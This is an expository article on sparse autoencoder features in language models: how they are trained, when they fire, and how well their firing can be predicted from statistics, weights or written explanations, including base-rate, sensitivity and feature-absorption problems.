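# Predicting when a sparse autoencoder feature fires, and what a good fit shows

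## Sparse autoencoder features and what it means for one to fire

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a language model to make that state readable. It takes the long list of numbers the model computes at one point in a text and rewrites it as a handful of active features from a dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. Many features seem to match something a person could name, such as Arabic script, sadness or a particular bridge. Researchers test these matches by prediction. They write down what a feature responds to and check the description against new text, estimate which subjects a dictionary will cover, and run the model on the autoencoder's output to measure how much of the model's performance remains. It is harder to tell whether success at any of these tests shows that the interpretation is right about the model,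 and the answer depends on what was predicted.

### The activation and its directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds to that vector:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term processes the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model turns the accumulated sum into probabilities for the next token (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). Components in different layers interact through this one vector, which is why *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls it a "shared communication channel". A sparse autoencoder decomposes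 the activation, which is the vector's value at one layer and one token.

There is no reason to expect each of the $d$ numbers in the residual stream to stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. If we apply a random invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that come next, the model behaves identically although every coordinate has changed. If the vectors carry meaning, it must therefore be in directions, which need not line up with the coordinate axes.

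A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these almost perpendicular directions to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because an activation along one direction also has a small component along many others, so one concept's presence looks like the faint presence of several. The interference stays low because most concepts are rare. Most text has nothing to do with bridges, for example, and two concepts with overlapping directions seldom occur on the same token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare or unimportant concepts can overlap with little harm, while common ones tend to get directions that overlap less with others.

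This remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models, but the argument for sparse autoencoders does not depend entirely on it. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that a sparse, accurate and readable decomposition would be worth having even if no set of directions could capture all of the model's computation.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

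The autoencoder has $F$ features, with $F$ usually much larger than $d$. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $w_i$, which reads the activation, a decoder vector $d_i$, which writes to the reconstruction, and a bias $b_i$. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps are:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

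$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's own activation, a single number. Some versions subtract a bias vector from $x$ before encoding, which changes nothing essential. Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to minimise, on average over a large number of tokens,

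$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to each feature's activation $f_i$ and is scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, the autoencoder could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

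This loss has no term for meaning or for the language model's output. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) counts the second omission as an advantage, because the features' effects on the output can then be used to check them afterwards.

The penalty also pushes feature activations below their correct values. For example, if a single feature's correct value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this shrinkage. They attribute it to using the encoder's output both to detect which features are active and to estimate how strongly, because the penalty is appropriate for detection but biases the estimates.

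*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty. Its TopK autoencoder computes all the pre-activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero, so the reconstruction error is the only term left in the basic loss. Whether a feature fires then depends on the pre-activations of all the other features on that token as well as its own, whereas under ReLU only its own matters. A value high enough to make a TopK feature fire on one token may therefore be too low on the next. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents a third design, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and passes any pre-activation above that threshold through unchanged.

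### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions and the dictionary three features, each with the same vector for encoder and decoder. All biases start at zero. One token comes from a text about Alcatraz, the island prison in San Francisco Bay, and has the activation (2, 0). Another comes from a text about the Golden Gate Bridge and has the activation (1.2, 1.6). Multiplying vector and activation coordinate by coordinate and adding up gives the pre-activations:

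| Feature | Vector | Alcatraz token (2, 0) | Bridge token (1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Alcatraz | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.2 |
| Baking | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1.6 | −1.92 |

On the Alcatraz token, ReLU sets the baking feature to zero and leaves two features firing, Alcatraz at 2 and the bridge at 1.2. The bridge feature fires, even though the text mentions no bridge, because its direction overlaps with the Alcatraz feature's. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.72, 0.96), and its squared error against the true activation is 1.44.

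Lowering the bridge feature's bias to −1.5 makes its pre-activation on the Alcatraz token 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. ReLU turns that into zero, and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0). The bias acts as a threshold because a ReLU feature fires when $w_i \cdot x$ exceeds $-b_i$, which is 1.5 here. But the same 1.5 is also subtracted on the bridge token, where it reduces the feature's activation from 2 to 0.5. A JumpReLU feature with zero bias and a threshold of 1.5 would have given 0 on the Alcatraz token and the full 2 on the bridge token.

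TopK with $k = 1$ and zero biases also gets both tokens right, keeping only the Alcatraz feature on one and only the bridge feature on the other. But if a token's activation represents both landmarks, only one of the two features can fire. With $k = 2$, the bridge feature fires on the Alcatraz token again.

Sparsity makes the task well posed. There are three unknown amounts and only two numbers to recover them from, so many combinations fit. For example, 3 of the bridge vector, 3.4 of Alcatraz and 4 of baking also add up to exactly (2, 0). Only the requirement that few features be active singles out "2 of Alcatraz".

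### Firing rates, dead features and labels

A feature fires on a token when its activation there is non-zero or, in some studies, above a stated threshold. The choice matters because weak activations are often the hardest to interpret, and predicting any firing is different from predicting strong firing. Firing is defined per token, so saying that a feature fires on a passage requires a rule, for instance that it fires on at least one token in the passage.

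A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens in a corpus on which it fires. The firing rates of all features in the dictionary sum to the average number of features active per token, called L0. A TopK autoencoder with 32,768 features and $k = 32$ therefore has an average firing rate of 1 in 1,024, though individual features can fire much more or less often.

Some features never fire. Templeton and colleagues count a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens, and Gao and colleagues use the same cutoff. A feature that fires at least once over such a sample is alive. The label depends on the sample. A good feature for something that appears once in a hundred million tokens would be counted as dead in about nine out of ten such samples.

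Most dead features are probably not of that kind. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two ways for a feature to die: its pre-activation is negative on every input, or, under TopK, it is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. They explain how this comes about before training has even begun by splitting the pre-activation, with biases at zero, around the mean activation $\mu$:

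$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second responds to the text. If one coordinate of the activation sits near 1,000 on all tokens while the others vary by about 1, an encoder weight of −0.01 on that coordinate contributes a constant −10, and no ordinary input will lift the sum above zero. A weight of +0.01 makes the feature fire on every token. Subtracting the mean first prevents both problems. Without this step, a feature that never fires stays dead because it gets no training signal through its encoder. Gao and colleagues provide a signal with an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a loss of this type to train its TopK autoencoders.

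A feature is part of the autoencoder, while a concept is a property of the text that a person can name, such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position*, and they reserve "interpretable feature" for a feature whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. In older work, Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for the property of the input itself, though they say they found no definition they were confident about.

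The explanation links the two. It is a short written description of what the feature fires on, now usually drafted by another language model. Peng and colleagues describe the basic recipe, which is to show the model texts on which the feature's activation is high alongside texts on which it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. The resulting label is a guess based on a sample of texts, even when it looks like an established name for the feature.

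### Four questions about one bridge

Take a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues found one in a dictionary of 34 million features. Four questions about it sound alike:

- Is the bridge in the text?
- Does the dictionary have a feature for the bridge?
- Does that feature fire on this text?
- Does its firing change what the model outputs?

Presence means that a dictionary has a feature dedicated to a given concept. Suppose a small autoencoder is applied to the sentence "We drove over the Golden Gate Bridge at dawn." One feature fires on San Francisco and another on large bridges, but the dictionary has no feature dedicated to this bridge, so presence fails. Presence is a property of the dictionary and doesn't depend on any particular sentence. Its absence doesn't show that the language model doesn't represent the bridge, or even that the reconstruction has lost it.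 Templeton and colleagues point out that broader features can together identify a specific thing, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify New York City.

*The dictionary has the feature, but it stays at zero.* Suppose a travel guide describes the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, as "the orange suspension bridge that joins San Francisco to Marin County." The bridge feature's pre-activation may still fall below the threshold, or $k$ other features may have higher pre-activations. The feature may also be narrower than its label and respond to the name but not to descriptions, a possibility that Templeton and colleagues raise for many of their features. A feature can also be broader than its label. Their bridge feature appears to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, much as the toy feature did on Alcatraz.

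A feature can fire without the output depending on it. Suppose the text reads "The sign on the Golden Gate Bridge gave the speed limit in miles per", and the next word is going to be "hour". A feature for the bridge correctly fires on "Bridge", but if we remove its contribution from the activation, "hour" very likely remains the model's first choice. The autoencoder is a separate network, and the language model runs without it. A feature's firing "changes the output" only in the sense that the part of the activation lying along its decoder vector makes a difference to later layers. Testing this requires changing the feature's activation inside the model and measuring what happens to the output, because the texts on which the feature fires can't show it. Templeton and colleagues write that examples of buggy text only support the claim that their feature for code errors responds to bugs, and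 they use interventions to test its effect on the output.

### Prediction and faithfulness

Researchers' predictions address different questions in this list. Predicting whether a feature will fire on an input, from its past statistics or a written explanation, concerns the feature and the text. Predicting whether the dictionary has a feature for a concept concerns the dictionary, and the usual evidence is how often the concept occurs in the training text. In a third kind, called substitution, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the model run on, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. This tests the effect of all the features together on the output, so any single label could still be wrong even if the result is good.

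An interpretation of a feature, or a set of features, is faithful to the extent that the role it describes matches the role the feature or set has in the model's computation. The term is older than sparse autoencoders. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and warn that human judgement of an interpretation's quality can only measure plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every interpretation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere, so a single counterexample proves little. "Fires on the Golden Gate Bridge" can be a largely faithful account of when a feature is active even if "the model uses this feature to recall facts about the bridge" is false of the same feature.

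*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness, which matters particularly for substitution. An interpretation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A lookup table and the schoolbook method of carrying digits both add any pair of two-digit numbers correctly, so comparing their answers cannot show which one is being used.

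## Predicting firing from statistics and simple rules

The simplest way to predict whether a feature will fire is to use its firing rate and ignore the text. If a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, predicting that it never fires is right 99.99% of the time. That prediction would be just as accurate for any other feature with the same rate, whatever the feature responded to, so its accuracy is not evidence for an interpretation. A useful predictor has to identify the rare tokens on which the feature fires, and some common measures differ little between predictors that do this and predictors that don't.

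### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor that gives each token a probability of firing is calibrated if the feature fires on 10% of the tokens given a 10% forecast, on half of those given a 50% forecast, and so on. To check this, we group tokens by forecast and plot the share of tokens in each group on which the feature fires against the forecast. This plot is called a calibration curve, and for a calibrated predictor it lies on the diagonal.

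A predictor that forecasts 0.0001 for every token puts all tokens in one group. The feature fires on 0.0001 of them, so the curve is a single point on the diagonal and the predictor is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because it gives the same forecast for a page about the Golden Gate Bridge as for a cake recipe. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to tokens on which the feature fires than to other tokens. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random firing token has a higher forecast than a random non-firing one, with ties counting half. A constant forecast scores 0.5. A predictor that gives 0.9 to every firing token and 0.8 to every other token gets the maximum score of 1, even though it is very poorly calibrated.

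The mean squared error of a forecast combines the two properties. If group $g$ holds a share $n_g$ of the tokens, has forecast $p_g$ and an observed firing rate $o_g$, and the overall rate is $r$, then

$$\text{error} = \sum_g n_g (p_g - o_g)^2 - \sum_g n_g (o_g - r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The first sum is the calibration error. The second measures how much the groups' firing rates differ from the overall rate, so a predictor can increase it only by discriminating. Both are zero for the constant forecast.

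Suppose the feature fires only on one word, which makes up 1 token in 5,000, and fires on half of its occurrences. Forecasting 0.5 on the word and 0 elsewhere is still calibrated, and it halves the squared error. The AUROC is above 0.9999. But anyone who treats each occurrence of the word as a firing will be wrong half the time.

### Base rates

The AUROC is so high in this example because it measures false alarms as a share of all the tokens on which the feature doesn't fire, and there are 9,999 of those for every firing. Balanced accuracy has the same problem, because it averages the share of firings that the rule catches and the share of non-firing tokens that it correctly predicts. It does handle the rule "never", which gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second and so scores only 0.5.

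A rule that catches 90% of the firings (its sensitivity, or recall) and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the other tokens has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.999)/2, or about 0.95. In a million tokens of natural text, the rule catches 90 of the 100 firings and gives about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 tokens. Its predictions of a firing are therefore right about 90 times in 1,090, a precision of about 8%.

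On a test set with equal numbers of firing and non-firing tokens, the same rule has a precision of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.001), or 99.9%. Balanced sets like this are useful because a random sample of a few hundred tokens would probably contain no firings. But precision on a balanced set does not carry over to natural text. To reach 90% precision there, the rule's false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000 non-firing tokens, which would barely change its balanced accuracy.

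There are two ways to set up such a measurement, and they are easy to confuse. One treats the feature as a detector for a concept. This is what Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) does in defining specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present given that the feature fires, and sensitivity as the likelihood that the feature fires given that the concept is present. (In medical statistics, "specificity" means something else, the share of negatives correctly left alone.) The other treats a rule as the detector and the feature's firing as the thing to detect. If the rule is "the feature fires wherever the concept is present", the terms swap over:

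| Probability | For the feature as detector | For the rule as detector |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present, given that the feature fires | Specificity | Recall |
| Feature fires, given that the concept is present | Sensitivity | Precision |

A feature can therefore have excellent specificity while its label is a poor guide to when it will fire.

### Tokens and patterns

A list of the tokens on which a feature has fired before predicts its firing better than the firing rate does. Gao and colleagues estimated how long such lists would be for features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They computed an effective number of tokens for each feature, which equals $m$ if the feature is equally active on $m$ different tokens in the model's vocabulary. This number was below 100 for about a quarter of the features, which form a geometrically distinct cluster, and went up to 1,000 for others.

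Predictions can still be poor when the list of candidate features is short. In one of their dictionaries for a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of context. Knowing that the token is "the" rules out most of the dictionary, but it isn't enough to predict which of these features will fire.

Patterns of several tokens capture some of the context. Gao and colleagues built such patterns automatically with an improved version of the Neuron to Graph method. For each feature, they took up to 16 random passages on which it fires and cut each one from the left to find the shortest ending that still produced at least half of the original activation. Then they replaced the remaining tokens one at a time with a meaningless padding token. If the feature still fired, that position became a wildcard.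 They also inserted padding at the start to test whether absolute position in the text mattered. The resulting collection of patterns is the explanation of the feature.

They measured both recall and precision. Recall is the probability that a pattern matches when the feature fires, which they computed on up to 16 further passages. Precision is the probability that the feature fires when a pattern matches.

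They wanted precision because a common way of scoring written explanations depends mostly on recall. For example, if a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "stop" gets a high score because it covers every firing, even though it also matches many cases where the feature doesn't fire. Catching this error requires checking a lot of text. Having a large language model read all of it takes a great deal of compute, while matching token patterns takes much less. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are rarer and more specific.

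Base rates also distort these scores. One autoencoder in their comparison had 2,048 features, 512 of them active on each token, so the average feature fired on a quarter of all tokens. Its features were easy to explain by this measure, but a rule that always predicts firing would have had an average precision of 25%.

Gao and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small with every feature's activation replaced by the value predicted from its fixed patterns. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a table of word-pair frequencies, but it still lost most of what the autoencoder's real activations preserve.

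### Likelihood ratios for simple concepts

For a few concepts, a formula can decide whether the concept is present without anyone reading the text. Bricken and colleagues used this for four features of their one-layer model, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). For a string $s$ they estimated

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

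The score is positive if the string is more likely in the given context than in the data as a whole. This is easy to estimate for the scripts, because they have their own blocks of characters. The researchers treated DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and base64 as random strings of its 64 characters.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, which is more than 600 times its base rate. To capture both specificity and sensitivity, Bricken and colleagues correlated the proxies with the features' activations:

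| Feature | Correlation with its proxy |
|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 |
| Base64 | 0.38 |

If both variables were binary, the correlation for a rare feature would be roughly $\sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$, so specificity and sensitivity of 74% each would give a correlation of about 0.74. This is only a rough guide, because the real correlations also depend on activation strength.

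The numbers reflect the proxy's errors as well as the feature's. In the DNA examples where the two disagreed, the feature was nearly always right. For instance, the proxy rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. The base64 proxy wrongly accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, and Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to this.

The Arabic feature has gaps. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and each time another Arabic feature fired instead. Where the model splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature fires only on the second. A person who knew only the label "Arabic script" could not have predicted either gap. Bricken and colleagues chose these concepts because they are easy to define. They say that a simple formula would be difficult to write for most features, such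 as one for text about fantasy games.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these predictors need text on which to observe the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do without it and use only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. Every token $t$ in the vocabulary has an embedding $e_t$, the vector that the model starts from when it reads that token. The alignment score of token $t$ with feature $i$ is the product of this embedding and the encoder vector $w_i$:

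$$\text{score}_i(t) = w_i \cdot e_t$$

Tokens with high scores should tend to switch the feature on. We can see when this ought to work by splitting the residual stream into the embedding and everything that later layers have added:

$$w_i \cdot h_\ell = w_i \cdot e_t + w_i \cdot (\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_\ell)$$

The score captures only the first term. The second term, which depends on the context, is small near the start of the model but can increasingly dominate in later layers.

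The results on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, are consistent with this. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens resemble each other in both spelling and embedding, and a few tokens dominate the scores. By this test, a very high share of features in the earliest layers are semantic on the input side. The share drops quickly in later layers and is negligible after the first third of the model.

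In Google's Gemma 2 models, by contrast, the share is high in the early layers, dips in the middle and rises again towards the end. These models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, and in the autoencoders trained on them, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions. A high score in a late layer may therefore reflect the tokens a feature promotes as output, which aren't necessarily the ones that make it fire.

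Liu and Deng checked their classification by having another language model judge whether the listed tokens belong together, for thousands of features and without access to the method's labels. Agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their interventions test the output side, and they point out that switching a feature off is the wrong test for the encoder's alignment with the embeddings. Neither check measures how often the listed tokens make the feature fire, so the score is better evidence about what an early-layer feature might respond to than about how well we can predict when it fires.

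### Weak firings and the Golden Gate Bridge

The 81% figure for Arabic script is an average over all activation strengths. When the feature is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are Arabic. Above an activation of 5, 98% are.

Templeton and colleagues found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet. They took about 1,000 firings of each of four features, including the bridge feature, and had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the label fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fired). The strongest activations all got high grades, and the grades fell as activations weakened.

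There are several possible explanations for weak activations that don't seem to match a feature's label. A weak activation may represent the model's low confidence that the concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations. Some weak firings do seem distantly related to the concept. For example, the feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

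A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" gives a false sense of security. By its reading of Anthropic's grades, the text at a median firing of this feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and the label fits only at very high activations, which the post puts at under 10% of firings. That figure was estimated by eye from a published graph, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but the overall pattern is consistent with what Templeton and colleagues report. The post adds that shutting a system down whenever its "code error" feature fires would cause too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold to avoid them would miss some real errors.

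Templeton and colleagues had already addressed this kind of worry in the original paper. They argue that high specificity matters most for the largest activations, because these have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They do not consider very weak activations especially meaningful, and report that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

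Bricken and colleagues made this argument earlier for their one-layer model, where it is strong because a feature's effect on the output is almost proportional to its activation. They write that for larger models it rests on conjectures and heuristics and is not watertight, a caveat that applies to Claude 3 Sonnet.

One commenter on the forum post suggests weighting each firing by its strength. Suppose 10% of firings are about the bridge and have an activation of 10, while the other 90% are about something else and have an activation of 0.5. The bridge firings then account for 1/(1 + 0.45), or 69%, of the total activation. The 69% figure is more relevant to the feature's influence, if influence is roughly proportional to activation. But the 10% figure is the relevant one for predicting whether the feature fires at all, so the objection still holds for that purpose. The label is reasonable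 if it means that the feature fires strongly on the bridge, but misleading if it is taken to mean that the feature fires only there.

Removing the weak firings makes prediction easier. A TopK autoencoder sets many small activations to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the recall of their token patterns was more than 1.5 times as high on TopK features as on ReLU features, while precision stayed above 0.9 times the ReLU value. They take this as evidence that TopK features have fewer spurious firings.

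### Does the feature fire when the concept is there?

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because we can collect a feature's firings and look at them. Measuring sensitivity requires text that contains the concept and was collected independently of the feature's firings. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check of sensitivity, finding that the bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages.

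Anthropic tried a larger test in July 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated how relevant each was to the four concepts, from 0 to 10. The bridge appeared too rarely to provide enough data. For the other three concepts (brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and tourist attractions), the researchers looked at the highly rated snippets and counted a feature as firing if it was active on at least one token. Even by this lenient standard, the named features did not fire on most of these snippets. The brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about proteins that inhibit the growth of nerve fibres, and the monuments feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat.

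Other features in the dictionary were more sensitive to the same concepts. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10. Anthropic suggests that several features together cover a broad topic, much as the Arabic features do, but could not explain all the clear instances this way. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like those shared at a lab meeting. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with reading "brain sciences" as a rule for when the feature fires.

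This test can't distinguish an unreliable feature from a reliable one whose label is too broad. To separate the two cases, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) dispense with the label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fires, with no description of the feature, and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which the feature fires.

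They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. An interpretability score of at least 0.9 means that a language model could predict a feature's firing well from a written explanation. Of the 1,347 features that scored this high, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who didn't know the origin of each text rated 79% of the texts on which the feature didn't fire as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts on which it did, so bad writing doesn't explain the failures.

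Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or lower. Almost none would score 0.2 or lower, so the 23 that did are solid evidence that some well-described features often fail to fire.

This result is much milder than Anthropic's, and the label probably explains part of the difference. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the prompt in early trials, the new texts became less likely to make the feature fire, apparently because the descriptions were too general. Their sample is also favourable, because they excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens and features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they drew. Average sensitivity fell as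 dictionaries grew wider in all seven types of autoencoder they compared.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, look for a cause in TopK autoencoders, where a feature has to be among the $k$ highest to fire. They took features that fire on a text and checked whether they still fire on a paraphrase. Using GPT-2, they trained autoencoders with three widths and three values of $k$ in every combination. Width hardly mattered over the range they tried, from 3,072 to 12,288 features. The value of $k$ did:

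| $k$ | Sensitivity of rarer features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Allowing more features to fire (a larger $k$) makes each less reliable because the additional ones have lower pre-activations. These values are close together, so a small change in wording can reorder the features. Reconstruction error fell as $k$ increased, so a researcher who chose $k$ by reconstruction alone would have picked the least reliable features.

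The distance between a feature's pre-activation and the cutoff can predict firing without a description of the feature. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The distance predicted which features would stop firing with an AUROC of 0.728 in the main layer studied and between 0.747 and 0.850 in six others.

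This study calls features "rare" if they are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is at least 50 times as often as 1 in 10,000. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's token vectors into a single vector before testing it, so their sensitivities do not measure firing on individual tokens. Their finding about width does not necessarily contradict that of Tian and colleagues, whose largest dictionaries were around 80 times as wide.

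### Feature absorption

The training objective rewards one kind of failure to fire, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied features for the first letter of a word, a convenient test because the right answer is always clear. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a more specific feature for "short" fires instead.

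To see why training produces this, suppose the model's activation has one coordinate for "starts with S" and one for "is the word *short*". The word "snake" has the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). Here are two possible dictionaries, with all biases at zero:

| Dictionary | Feature | Encoder | Decoder | Fires on "snake" | Fires on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Starts with S | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
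| Separate | Short | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Starts with S | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | Short | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. In the separate dictionary, "short" needs two features, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. In the absorbed dictionary, a negative encoder weight keeps the S feature silent on exactly this word, and the "short" feature writes both coordinates by itself. Its decoder vector has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training on this loss therefore favours the absorbed dictionary. Training a TopK autoencoder favours absorption for a similar reason, since it frees one of the $k$ places for something else.

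This works only because the concepts form a hierarchy. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" that writes both coordinates never writes the S coordinate for a word that doesn't start with S. The same holds for other pairs of a general and a specific concept. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that doesn't fire when an "algebra" feature does.

We can't find the problem by looking at the S feature's firings. Every word it fires on starts with S, so its specificity is perfect and "starts with S" is the natural explanation to write down. The exceptions depend on which other features the dictionary contains, and the explanation doesn't identify them. Wider dictionaries have more specific features that could fire in its place, which may be part of why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in them. Measures of reconstruction don't detect the gap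 either, because the "short" feature supplies the S that the general feature leaves out.

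## Predicting firing from a written explanation

A formula can pick out Arabic script, but for most features nobody knows how to write one. A language model can apply a rule written in ordinary words instead, such as "discussions of neuroscience". This lets researchers test an explanation on new text without reading the text themselves, in four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and the autoencoder, and record where the feature fires.
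2. Show a language model (the explainer) some passages on which the feature fires, and ask it for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a second language model (the judge), along with passages that the explainer has not seen. The judge predicts firing from the explanation alone, without access to the feature's activations.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations to get the explanation's prediction score.

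The same model can do both jobs if the judge starts a new conversation and only the explanation carries over.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used open-source version. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text and used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. For each feature, they showed it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed. The explainer has little chance of describing a feature that responds to something further back in the text than these short passages reach, and Paulo and colleagues leave such features to future work.

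### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations, pooled over all tokens in all test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the actual activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the prediction, and the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the predictions increase exactly linearly with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

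In *detection*, the judge sees an unmarked passage and answers whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and answers whether those tokens fit the explanation. In half of the fuzzing passages, the marked tokens are the ones where the feature fires. In the other half, the feature doesn't fire on any token, marked or not. The score for both tasks is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

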